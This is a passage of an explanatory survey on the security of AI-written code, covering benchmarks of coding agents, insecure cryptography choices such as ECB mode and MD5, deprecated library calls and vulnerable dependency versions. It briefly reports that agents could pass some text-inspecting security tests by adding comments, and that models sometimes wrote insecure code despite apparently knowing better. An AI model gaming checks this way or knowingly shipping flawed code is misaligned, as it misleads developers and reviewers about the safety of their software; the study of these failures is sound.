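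Newer models did not reliably write more secure code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the summer 2026 group, with 68% of its solutions secure, but the previous year's leader, the smaller GPT-5 Mini, had reached 72%. Six of the 11 models in the summer group scored between 50% and 53%.

### Agents on whole projects

Academic benchmarks have moved from single functions to complete applications, and from static analysers to real attacks on the running program. In *BaxBench* (2025), models write the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 application descriptions with each of 14 programming frameworks. Even the best of 11 models from early 2025 rarely wrote code that was both correct and secure.

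Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, gave agents 186 requests for new features in existing open-source projects. Human programmers had originally written a vulnerable version of each feature. An agent using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 57% of the requests but working and secure code for only 11.8%, so about four out of five working solutions were vulnerable. Adding hints about the vulnerability to the request did not solve the problem.

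The benchmark by Wu and colleagues covers 150 vulnerabilities of 24 types in seven languages. Each vulnerability has three versions, making 450 tasks. The six models tested produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure most often, in 25.1% of tasks, and the other five ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%.

Success often depended on the version of the task. Even the best model solved all three versions for only 12% of the vulnerabilities. An agent that avoided a flaw when it rewrote one function might well introduce it when it rewrote the whole file. Agents produced fewer working programs on larger tasks, but their security results did not get worse.

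In the study by Wu and colleagues, security experts found that many existing tests inspected the program's text, so an agent could pass some of them just by adding certain comments. The experts replaced these tests with ones that attack the running program. As a control, they pasted the official fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that the code still failed. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose model Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was also one of the models tested. It ranked in the middle of the group, which gives no sign of an advantage.

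Some security rules depend on decisions the agent has no way of knowing, such as which users may see which records. The models almost never avoided weaknesses of this kind. Some of these failures, and so part of the low scores, may reflect an incomplete request more than a tendency to write insecure code. A developer who gives an agent such a request would still end up with a vulnerable program.

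Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports on an experiment by DryRun Security in which Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each built two applications from scratch, a browser game and a web application for families. Of the agents' 30 pull requests, 26 (87%) contained at least one vulnerability. DryRun sells automated code review and used its own product to check the code, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

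Every agent wrote code to limit how fast a user can send requests, which slows down password guessing, but never connected it to the application. The agents also built a login check for ordinary web requests but left it off the game's live connection. These flaws are missing connections between sound parts, so no single line is an insecure snippet that someone could trace to an old tutorial.

### Copying from the project at hand

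Existing code can influence current agents much as a neighbouring function influenced Copilot in 2021, and agents read much more of a project before they write. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in two versions of a project that differed only in whether similar existing code was secure, so any difference in the results must come from that code.

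In the first part, agents added a web application to a folder that held other, unrelated applications. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours. In the second part, agents filled in missing memory-handling code in 20 pairs of tasks from well-known C and C++ projects. The gap between secure and insecure surroundings averaged 35.4 points. One likely reason for the difference between the two parts is that the missing code closely resembled other code in the same project, whereas the web applications were independent of each other.

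The C and C++ tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both newer than the models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Warning the agents to be careful about existing code reduced this effect but did not remove it, and telling them to follow the project's style made it stronger. When the researchers asked agents to explain a vulnerable choice, 76.5% of the explanations were that the agent had followed other code in the project. Such explanations may not describe what happened inside the model, but these are consistent with the experiment's results.

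This differs from copying from the training corpus, because an agent could have learned good habits from public code and still imitate a bad example in front of it. But the two reinforce each other. If an agent repeats a flaw from a public project, the project then contains two copies for future models to learn from. Sun and colleagues also asked the agents to look for bugs in the vulnerable code they had written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases.

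### Why the rates differ so widely

The headline figures measure different things:

| Test | Writing model | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot, 2021 | CodeQL and researchers | 40% of short programs vulnerable |
| Majdinasab and colleagues | Copilot, 2023 | CodeQL and researchers | 27% of short programs vulnerable |
| Veracode | Models of 2026 | Veracode's analyser | 44% of single functions vulnerable |
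| DryRun, in Help Net Security | Three agents | DryRun's review agent | 87% of pull requests vulnerable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | Security tests | 11.8% of features working and secure |
| Wu and colleagues | Claude Fable 5 | Attacks on the running program | 25.1% of tasks working and secure |

The measured vulnerability rate depends heavily on the size of the unit tested. A pull request can contain dozens of decisions, and one bad decision makes the whole request vulnerable. If an agent made ten independent risky decisions and got each one wrong 18% of the time, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. The 87% rate for pull requests could therefore reflect a much lower rate per decision than the 40% for Copilot's short programs.

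The choice of tasks has a similarly large effect. Zhao and colleagues chose features that people had already got wrong, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest cases. Other tests use tasks where the flaw is unlikely, for example because a web framework handles the dangerous step. Results also vary by programming language. In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results that range from 25% for JavaScript snippets to at least 62% for C programs.

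The choice of detector can completely change a test's result. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven older models on Python tasks derived from Pearce and colleagues' scenarios. CodeQL's existing queries found no instances of six of the 12 weaknesses, including SQL injection, so the researchers used GPT-4o to search for those six instead. GPT-4o was also one of the seven models tested, so it judged its own code and may have overlooked the same weaknesses when checking the code as when writing it.

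Detectors that look for only one weakness can also make a repair seem better than it is. When Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues used special prompts or extra training to make models avoid a weakness, some of the corrected programs contained a new one, often in the code that checked the user's input. A test like the original Copilot study's would have counted those programs as safe. Attacking a running program gives firmer evidence, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists, though a failed one doesn't rule it out.

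The choice of model makes a modest difference by comparison. The best and worst models in Veracode's summer group are 18 points apart, while the easiest and hardest weaknesses are about 74 points apart. The six models in Wu and colleagues' benchmark are within nine points of each other. Models from competing companies evidently do poorly on many of the same tasks. Shared training data could cause this, but so could tasks that omit information every model would need.

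Newer models may nevertheless be improving on some kinds of work. Sun and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks of complete applications and real projects, and say that newer generations produce fewer vulnerabilities, though still a significant number. Veracode's flat average doesn't contradict this, because half of Veracode's tasks concern two weaknesses on which almost every model fails.

### Misplaced confidence

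These tests examine code before anyone can correct it. Perry and colleagues' *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022) instead studied people working with a model. According to Majdinasab and colleagues' summary, programmers with access to one of OpenAI's code models wrote significantly less secure code than those without. They were nevertheless more confident that their code was secure, and Morkonda and colleagues warn that such a false sense of security may lead developers to rely on these tools alone.

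A second user study, by Sandoval and colleagues, found no significant difference in security between code written with an assistant and code written without one. Its tasks involved pointers and arrays in C, so the two studies' results may differ because the tasks did. Both studies date from 2022, when people typically accepted suggestions a few lines at a time and could read each one. An agent can now write an entire feature before anyone reads the code.

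## Outdated cryptography in generated code

Outdated encryption passes ordinary tests because the program still encrypts and decrypts its files correctly. Three outdated choices recur in tests of code models: AES encryption in ECB mode, RSA keys shorter than 2,048 bits, and fast hash functions for passwords.

### Why the three choices are unsafe

AES is a sound way to encrypt data with a secret key, but it encrypts only one 16-byte block at a time. Longer data needs a mode of operation, a procedure for applying AES to many blocks. The simplest mode, ECB (electronic codebook), encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks of text become identical blocks of encrypted output (ciphertext).

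Suppose a payroll file is encrypted in ECB mode and stores each salary in one 16-byte block, such as `salary=000052000`. Someone who steals the encrypted file can see which employees earn the same salary. An employee who can change the file can copy the director's encrypted block over their own and get the director's salary, without knowing the key.

The first Java version below uses ECB, although the name appears nowhere in the code:

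```java
// outdated: Java selects ECB
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] encrypted = c.doFinal(message);

// current alternative: GCM
byte[] nonce = new byte[12];
new SecureRandom().nextBytes(nonce);
Cipher c = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
c.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new GCMParameterSpec(128, nonce));
byte[] encrypted = c.doFinal(message);
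```

If the programmer names only AES, Java's standard library defaults to ECB. The second version uses GCM, a newer mode, and adds a nonce, a value that the program must use only once with a given key. The same salary therefore encrypts differently each time. GCM also attaches a 128-bit tag that reveals changes, so decryption would fail if someone copied the director's block. The program stores the nonce next to the ciphertext, since it doesn't have to be secret.

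RSA uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt. The public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the two primes can compute the private key. The key length is the length of that product in bits. Researchers factored a 512-bit product in 1999, and better methods and faster computers have since made it possible to factor longer ones. MITRE, which maintains the CWE catalogue, recommends at least 2,048 bits, and most programs can be fixed by changing one number.

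The third choice is how to store passwords. A website should store only a hash of each password, a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, has been considered insecure since 2004 because attackers can create two inputs with the same hash, as *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) notes. For passwords, its speed is the bigger problem. A machine that tests ten billion MD5 hashes a second can try all of the roughly 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters in 21 seconds. SHA-256, a newer function, doesn't share MD5's weakness of matching hashes, but it is also too fast for storing passwords.

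Functions designed for passwords repeat their work many times, and with 100,000 repetitions the same search would take roughly 24 days. They also mix in a salt, a random value stored with each password, so an attacker has to search separately for every user and can't prepare a table of hashes in advance.

### What Codex chose

In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues tested the first two choices. They wrote five prompts that asked Codex to create RSA keys or set up AES encryption with various Python libraries, basing them on a vulnerability database from the software company SonarSource. Codex models of several sizes produced about 30,000 samples, and the researchers discarded some they expected to fail when run. They counted a program as clearly insecure only if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or AES in ECB mode, because cryptographers agree that both are insecure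 and a script can detect them.

The paper charts the rates without giving percentages and says the models chose clearly insecure settings in "a significant fraction of cases". As in the first Copilot test, the researchers ignored other flaws, so the full rate of bad settings was probably higher.

The largest Codex model had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the researchers found no robust trend between size and insecure code. They concluded that insecure code, at least here, was an alignment issue, meaning that a model can do what the user wants but does something else. Writing code for a 2048-bit key takes no more skill than for a 1024-bit key, and if Codex had lacked the ability, larger models should have done better, as they did on programming problems.

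Next-token training would also explain the flat result, because a larger model predicts its corpus more accurately, including the ECB calls. The alignment interpretation requires that Codex could tell a safe setting from an unsafe one, but the test didn't establish this. Elsewhere in the appendix, Codex did worse than simple static analysers at finding vulnerabilities. Later studies provide better evidence of what information models have about the settings they use.

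### How often people make the same mistakes

Codex had plenty of bad examples to learn from. *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) found at least one mistake in 10,327 of 11,748 Android apps that used cryptographic functions (88%). Crypto Fails (2013), a blog about cryptographic errors, lists the six rules the study checked. The first forbids ECB mode, and others forbid constant keys, constant salts and fewer than 1,000 iterations in password hashing.

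The 88% is a share of whole apps, so a single wrong call makes an app count as flawed, as with DryRun's pull requests. Many apps also include the same third-party libraries, along with their mistakes. A later test of 1,780 popular apps found a broken hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1 in 1,764, according to SoS-VO's *Popular Android Apps Are Rife With Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*. Some of those uses must be harmless, since MD5 can still detect accidental damage to a file. But a use that looks harmless can also be unsafe. The Go web framework Beego received a CVE in 2024 for using MD5 to name cache entries.

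*MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) examined 9,403 servers that connect AI models to outside tools and found misuse in 19.7% of those that use cryptography. This is much lower than the 2013 figure, but the two studies used different rules and detectors, so the difference doesn't measure progress.

The definition of a cryptographic mistake also changes over time. Egele and colleagues set a minimum of 1,000 iterations for password hashing, a rule set that researchers used in 2022 requires 10,000, and a 2026 study uses 100,000 in its secure examples. An unchanged program from 2013 that uses 5,000 iterations meets the first minimum but not the second.

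In *GitHub Considered Harmful?*, Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato (2022) manually extracted 213 sequences of cryptographic calls from 42 Java projects, the kind of code that models learn from. They found rules of correct use for 206 of the sequences, and 59.7% of those 206 broke at least one rule. The most common misuse was skipping a required step, such as generating a proper key before encrypting. Insecure defaults, mostly the ECB default shown above, came second. About as many sequences converted text to bytes without specifying the encoding, which can make an integrity check fail but seldom helps an attacker.

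The team then tested DeepAPI, an older and much smaller model that turns a description into a sequence of Java calls. Its developers had trained it on about 7.5 million sequences from GitHub, few of which involved cryptography. Tony and colleagues retrained one version on their own sequences and trained another on those sequences alone. They used BLEU, a measure of how closely two sequences match, to compare the output with both the original GitHub code and their corrected version of it.

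| Model | Match with GitHub code | Match with corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepAPI | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| DeepAPI, retrained on cryptography | 26.3% | 22.9% or 19.2% (the paper gives both) |
| Trained only on cryptography | 37.6% | 31.9% |

Each model's output resembled the flawed originals slightly more than the corrected versions, which is consistent with the models learning the misuse along with the rest of the code. But the scores are a weak measure of security, because the GitHub sequences themselves scored 80% against the corrected code even though most of them contained a misuse. The models' output differed so much from both versions that the researchers saw no point in counting the misuses in it.

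### Java programs written by GPT-4

In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to complete 48 programming tasks, such as encrypting a message or storing a key, without telling it to follow secure coding practices. They requested 30 answers per task and kept the 946 programs that were valid and used a suitable, current API. They checked the cryptographic and secure-connection code with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for cryptography, and corrected its results by hand. They inspected the remaining programs manually.

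About 70% of the programs contained a misuse, and for 23 of the tasks every program did. The rate depended heavily on the job:

| Task | Programs with a misuse |
|---|---|
| Generating random numbers | 3% |
| Hashing data | 19% |
| Encrypting with a public key | 24% |
| Encrypting with a secret key | 100% |
| Storing keys and passwords | 100% |

Most of the programs with secret-key encryption used ECB mode. Some programs created RSA keys of 1,024 or 512 bits, and some hashed data with MD5 or SHA-1. When GPT-4 derived keys from passwords, it sometimes used fewer than 1,000 iterations.

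For Java's main cryptographic library, the misuse rate was 62%. Mousavi and colleagues compare this with an earlier survey of more than 2,000 Java projects on GitHub, in which 64% of uses of the library were wrong. They suggest a possible link with GPT-4's training data, but two similar averages are weak evidence of one, because the mix of tasks in the study differed from the mix of uses in the projects.

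The library's design also played a part. Because Java defaults to ECB, a model, like a human programmer, can end up using that mode without having learned to prefer it. The same line of code would be safe if the default were a safer mode.

GPT-4 sometimes generated code that used MD5 alongside an explanation that recommended SHA-256. This supports the alignment interpretation better than the flat trend in Codex does, because GPT-4 was evidently able to produce the better choice. Similarly, people copied the file-server snippet without the warnings in the comments.

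### Signs that models can tell the difference

In *Many Repairs, One Direction*, Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues (2026) looked for this knowledge inside the models. They built 48,000 pairs of programs in four languages. The programs in each pair differed in one cryptographic decision, such as whether to use ECB or a safer mode, or a 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit RSA key. When a model processes a program, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. For each pair, they subtracted the insecure program's activations from the secure program's, then combined the differences into a single direction for each model.

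They then had five open models write 6,000 new programs each. Without help, the models made the secure choice in 46% to 64% of the programs. Adding the direction to the models' activations during writing raised that rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Adding it still raised the rate by 4 to 13 points on types of misuse that the researchers had left out when they computed the direction.

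So the models must represent something that separates secure from insecure cryptography in general, but they use it only partly when they write code. It could be a general sense of what modern code looks like rather than an understanding of attacks. The five models are also small and date from 2024. Some of the extra secure programs didn't work, so the share that were both secure and structurally valid rose by only 2 to 10 points.

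Flaw rates were higher in a test of larger and somewhat newer models. In *CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026), seven models each wrote 2,250 Python programs for 150 cryptographic tasks. The share of programs with at least one flaw ranged from 56% for Qwen2.5 Coder 7B, a small open model, to 89% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was 70% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

The researchers wrote each task in three versions. One encouraged an insecure shortcut, one didn't mention security, and one listed good practices and forbade known mistakes. Across all models, 77%, 74% and 72% of the programs were flawed, respectively. The secure version often prevented the mistake it named, but other flaws remained, most often a missing check for whether the data had been altered. For example, a model can avoid ECB as instructed and still choose another mode that lacks GCM's authentication tag, which detects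 such changes.

These percentages depend on a strict definition of a flaw. The catalogue lists 58 types of flaw, including leaving a password in memory longer than necessary, which is hard to avoid in Python because a program can't overwrite a text string. Longer programs also have more room for flaws, which may partly explain why a small model did best.

### Copied misuse and invented functions

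Models also call cryptographic functions that no library ever had, so these errors, unlike the ones above, can't have been copied. A Java or Rust compiler rejects an invented function, and a Python program fails when it reaches the call. The use of ECB is harder to notice because the code compiles, runs and returns the right output.

In the Java study, GPT-4 added a meaningless "draft10" to the name of a Google login library and imported an Android checking service that doesn't exist. Mousavi and colleagues removed programs that failed to compile for such reasons, so the 70% does not include these errors.

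In Rust, a language with very strict compile-time checks, the main problem was that generated code failed to compile. For *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for programs using one of two modern encryption methods, AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305. They used four styles of prompt and took ten samples of each combination, which gave them 240 programs. Only 56 (23.3%) compiled, and none of the ChaCha20-Poly1305 programs from GPT-4o or DeepSeek Coder did.

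The researchers attribute 41.3% of the failures to invented functions, which is probably too high. They give `generate_nonce()` as an example of a non-existent function, but one of their prompts recommends it and a program that compiled calls it. Some models may have called a real function incorrectly or left out a required import.

When asked to reason about security first, the models wrote programs that compiled 6.7% of the time, compared with 35% for the plainest prompt. They could explain why a nonce must never repeat but still call the library incorrectly. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study used a temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Ten samples therefore carry much less information than ten independent programs would.

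Among the 56 programs that compiled, the study's own analyser flagged 32 (57%), all for `unwrap()`, a Rust shortcut that stops the program when an operation fails. An attacker could use it to crash a service by sending damaged data, but not to read secrets. Only two programs had critical flaws, a hard-coded key in one and a repeated nonce in the other. None of the programs used a deprecated API. However, every prompt named a modern encryption method and a library version, so the models had no occasion to choose ECB. The Rust study therefore provides little evidence on whether models still default to outdated cryptography, though it suggests that naming the method in the request prevents the use of ECB.

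### Asking models to find the misuse

If models know that ECB and MD5 are unsafe, they should object to them when reviewing code. *Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with static analysers, including CryptoGuard, at finding cryptographic misuse in two public collections of Java test programs, CryptoAPI-Bench and part of the OWASP Benchmark. It also tested GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 30 cases from a third collection, MASC, in which the misuse is disguised.

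| Test programs | Reviewer | Misuses missed | Sound programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoAPI-Bench | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 144 | 37 of 37 |
| CryptoAPI-Bench | CryptoGuard | 24 of 144 | 19 of 37 |
| OWASP Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 477 | 498 of 498 |
| OWASP Benchmark | CryptoGuard | 40 of 477 | 27 of 498 |
| MASC, disguised | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 29 | 1 of 1 |
| MASC, disguised | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 of 29 | 0 of 1 |

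GPT-4o-mini missed very few of the flawed programs, but it reported every sound program in all three collections as flawed. A script that always answered "misuse" would have done equally well on the OWASP programs.

Masood and Vargas Martin rank GPT-4o-mini first on CryptoAPI-Bench by F-score, which combines the share of misuses found with the share of reports that are correct. It scored 87.6%, ahead of CryptoGuard's 84.8%, but a script that always answers "misuse" would score 88.6% because four-fifths of the benchmark's programs are flawed. The researchers argue that missing a flaw is worse than raising a false alarm. This is reasonable up to a point, but a tool that flags every program doesn't help a developer decide which to fix first. The researchers suspect that the model treated general advice on good practice as a finding, especially in longer programs.

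The disguised cases are more informative because the model's explanations show some of what it detected. One program sets the cipher name with `"AES".replace("A", "D")`, which produces DES, a cipher from the 1970s whose key is short enough to guess. GPT-4o-mini identified the cipher as DES and explained why it was the weaker choice. Static analysers can fail on much simpler changes. CryptoGuard, for example, misses DES if the name is in lower case. Gemini missed about a fifth of the disguised misuses. It passed the single sound program, but flagged 19 of 25 sound samples from the other two collections.

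The GPT-4o judge in *CIPHER*, which looked for flaws in the generated programs, had a more balanced result. Manolov and colleagues told it to choose from the 58 listed types, quote the lines that proved each flaw, and ignore reassuring comments and variable names, which is stricter than a plain request to find misuse. They combined several passes by majority vote. When they checked 210 of the programs by hand, the judge had found 85% of the flaws, and 87% of its reports were correct.

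Requiring proof may have reduced the indiscriminate warnings, but the two studies used different models and programs, so the instructions may not be the only cause. The size of the check is also a concern. Manolov and colleagues describe the 210 programs as 9.33% of those judged, which fits the output of one model but not the 15,750 programs that all seven models wrote in total. The judge may have been less accurate on the programs that were not checked.

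GPT-4o also judged programs written by newer OpenAI models. Manolov and colleagues warn that this shared lineage could cause correlated errors, which a judge from another company might avoid. If GPT-4o tends to miss the flaws that OpenAI's models introduce, the choice of judge could explain part of the gap between GPT-5.1's 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 89%.

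## Deprecated library calls and vulnerable library versions

Most outdated library calls were once correct, and many vulnerable library releases had no known flaws when programmers first chose them. String-joined SQL queries and ECB mode, by contrast, were already mistakes when programmers used them. To avoid outdated calls and vulnerable releases, a model has to learn what changed later, but many of its training examples date from before the change.

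### One function, replaced twice

The neural network library PyTorch has a function for least squares, the standard way to fit a line or another model to data. In August 2019 the maintainers deprecated the function, originally called `torch.gels`, in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. A programmer who followed their advice in 2020 wrote code that is now out of date.

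```python
# deprecated in PyTorch 1.9
x = torch.lstsq(b, A).solution[:A.size(1)]

# replacement
x = torch.linalg.lstsq(A, b).solution
```

The replacement takes its two arguments in the opposite order, so changing only the function's name makes the program solve a different problem, often without an error message. A current version of PyTorch stops the program at the old call.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) use this pair as an example in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, but wrongly describe it as a move between packages that left the arguments unchanged. They searched the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, including PyTorch, NumPy, pandas and TensorFlow. They kept 145 pairs of old and new functions where they could find both in public repositories.

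The team collected 9,022 pieces of code that called a deprecated function and 19,103 that called a replacement. They cut each piece just before the call, which gave 28,125 prompts, and had seven models write the next line. Each model always picked the most probable token.

Many of the resulting lines called neither function in the pair, so the researchers left those out and calculated a deprecated usage rate:

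deprecated usage rate = old calls ÷ (old calls + replacement calls)

If 4 of 100 lines call the old function, 6 call the replacement and 90 do something else, the rate is 40%.

| Model | Lines with either function | Deprecated usage rate, all prompts | Old surrounding code | Current surrounding code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 24.9% | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8% | 32.6% | 89.6% | 11.3% |
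| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 34.2% | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0% | 27.2% | 69.7% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 34.4% | 79.4% | 17.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 86.9% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 37.4% | 85.7% | 17.8% |

The overall rates of 25% to 38% count only the lines in which a model used either the old function or its replacement. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 37.4% as the share of GPT-3.5's API predictions that are deprecated, but GPT-3.5 called the old function in about 1,400 of its 28,125 lines, or 5%. The overall rates also depend on the mix of prompts, and the researchers who measured them happened to find about twice as much current code as old code. The separate rates for up-to-date and old files are more useful. When the models used either function, they chose the old one 9% to 18% of the time in up-to-date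 files and 70% to 90% of the time in old files.

### Clues in the surrounding code

To find out why the two rates differ so much, Wang and colleagues examined the probabilities that the six open models assigned to each name. They gave a model the unfinished code, then added the old function's name one token at a time, recording each token's probability just before adding it. They did the same with the new name. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole name, so a three-token name with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. The researchers added the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives the same ranking.

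In all six models, the old names were more probable on average after old code, and the new names were more probable after current code. The method favors shorter names, because every extra token lowers the total, but name length can't explain the reversal. The models had evidently learned both functions, and the surrounding code affected which was more likely.

For a typical pair of deprecated function and replacement, the code around one and the code around the other shared only 27% of their variable and function names. A file that already uses other functions from `torch.linalg`, for example, probably dates from after PyTorch's reorganisation. One neighbouring function had a similarly strong effect on Copilot's SQL queries in 2021.

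The models did worse where the surrounding code gave weaker clues. Deprecated usage rates were below 20% for NumPy and scikit-learn but 50% to 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues point out that when maintainers only move a function, the code around it stays much the same. The highest rates, up to 100%, were for Transformers, the library whose old and new code were most alike. But seaborn, a charting library, had the least similar code of the eight and still had rates of 20% to 60%, so similarity is only part of the explanation.

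Larger models were no better at avoiding deprecated functions. Among the three CodeGen models, the overall rate of deprecated calls rose with size, partly because the larger models followed outdated surrounding code more closely. This is what one would expect if they had become better at continuing the code in the prompt.

### Newer models and updated documentation

None of those seven models is recent, and most are very small. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested more capable models on 328 Python problems, each specifying a library version, and ran every solution with that version installed. OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 51.2% of the problems, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 each solved about 49%. In one failed attempt, GPT-4o mini adjusted a seaborn chart with the setting `bw`, which the specified version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

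These failures don't show how often models use deprecated calls. The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, and sometimes the specified version requires the older call, so a model can fail by using a function that is too new. It can also fail by making an ordinary programming error. The benchmark tests whether a model can match its code to a given version, usually one that existed before its knowledge cutoff.

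When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 the error message from a short test that its code had failed, its success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini improved even more, from 44.2% to 68.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without running the code had mixed results and reduced o1's score from 51.2% to 41.2%.

A programmer can also give the model the current documentation. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would then follow it instead of what they had learned in training. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023: 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. They deliberately chose 11 models with earlier training cutoffs, so even the strongest, GPT-4o mini, was not a recent model.

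When the models were given a short description of the change that included the recommended replacement, they used the replacement in an average of 59% of the tasks involving deprecated functions. The average rose to 95% when the researchers added the replacement's full documentation.

Using a changed function correctly was harder. Across all three kinds of change, 66.4% of the programs that followed the update ran without error when the model had the documentation, compared with 42.6% when it had only the description. Models had the most trouble with modified functions, perhaps because they used the familiar settings along with the familiar name. They also sometimes ignored newly added functions. When Ashik and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for an example of NumPy's `unique_values`, it called the older `unique` and named the result `unique_values`.

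### Ways to correct outdated calls

Researchers have tried correcting the output, adding information to the request and changing the model itself. To correct the output, Wang and colleagues wrote a program that checks each completed line against the list of deprecated functions. If it finds one, it deletes the name and everything after it, inserts the replacement and has the model write the rest. This lets the model rewrite the arguments to suit the new function, which matters for a function like `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

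This method produced a line with the new function in 85% to nearly 100% of cases where a model had used an old function in current code. Only 31% to 48% of the corrected lines matched what the original programmer had written, although some of the others may have been valid. Occasionally the model undid the correction. After the program inserted TensorFlow's `tf.saved_model.load`, for example, one model continued the name with `_meta_graph_def`, producing a call to a function that doesn't exist.

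The method requires control over how the model generates text, which users of GPT-3.5 don't have, so the researchers instead added a comment to its prompt asking for the new function. GPT-3.5 then used the new function 97% of the time, but only 20.5% of the lines matched the original. In both versions, someone has to keep the list of replacements up to date.

Retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt, can cover changes made after the training cutoff without retraining. The results from Ashik and colleagues are probably close to the best that retrieval could have achieved with their models, because the researchers supplied the right page every time. A real system would first have to find that page, which is difficult if the programmer is unaware of the change and the model's training data predates it.

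Model editing changes selected parameters to replace one piece of knowledge. Lin and colleagues compared ten editing methods on three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, then improved the best one by restricting it to the layers most relevant to the function. The table compares their method with replacement during generation on Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest of the three models.

| Result | Replacement during generation | Model editing |
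|---|---|---|
| New function used, on the code used for the edit | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| Whole line matches, on the code used for the edit | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| New function used, on different code | 97.2% | 74.3% |
| Whole line matches, on different code | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| Unrelated calls left unchanged | 99.2% | 88.1% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that editing is better at getting the arguments right, but its advantage was large only on code for which they had just trained the model to produce that exact line. The advantage shrank when they reworded that code, and it disappeared in all three models on different code that needed the same function. Editing does make generation faster, because the model doesn't have to write part of the line twice.

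The study also shows that a later training cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Two of the three models still produced the old functions in the test, even though maintainers had deprecated all of those functions before the models' training data ended. The test included only prompts where this happened, so it can't measure how often it happens.

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing something. Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, applied it to deprecated function calls in four small models. In StarCoder2 3B, it reduced the share of outputs that called a deprecated function from 57.4% to 11.7% on the prompts used for training. But the share with neither the deprecated function nor its replacement rose from 35.4% to 69.7%, so the model had mostly learned to write something other than the replacement.

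When the researchers also rewarded the model during training for using the replacement function, deprecated calls fell to 4.2% and the replacement appeared in 51.6% of outputs. But the model's first-attempt success rate on standard programming problems fell from 18.0% to 15.2%, a drop of about a sixth, although Tran and colleagues describe its general ability as preserved.

For most developers, giving the model current information is more practical than editing or unlearning, which require access to the model's parameters and new training whenever a library changes. This also applies to choosing which release of a library to install.

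### Releases with known vulnerabilities

A Python project can "pin" a library to an exact release with a line such as `requests==2.31.0`. Pinning gives everyone the same code, but it also keeps any flaws in that release. For example, a model might write a working program and recommend version 41.0.3 of the `cryptography` library, which installs normally but has seven known CVEs.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 programming questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. They asked the models to give library versions either in a comment beside each import or in a separate `requirements.txt` file, the usual place for them. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries in comments but only 6% in the file.

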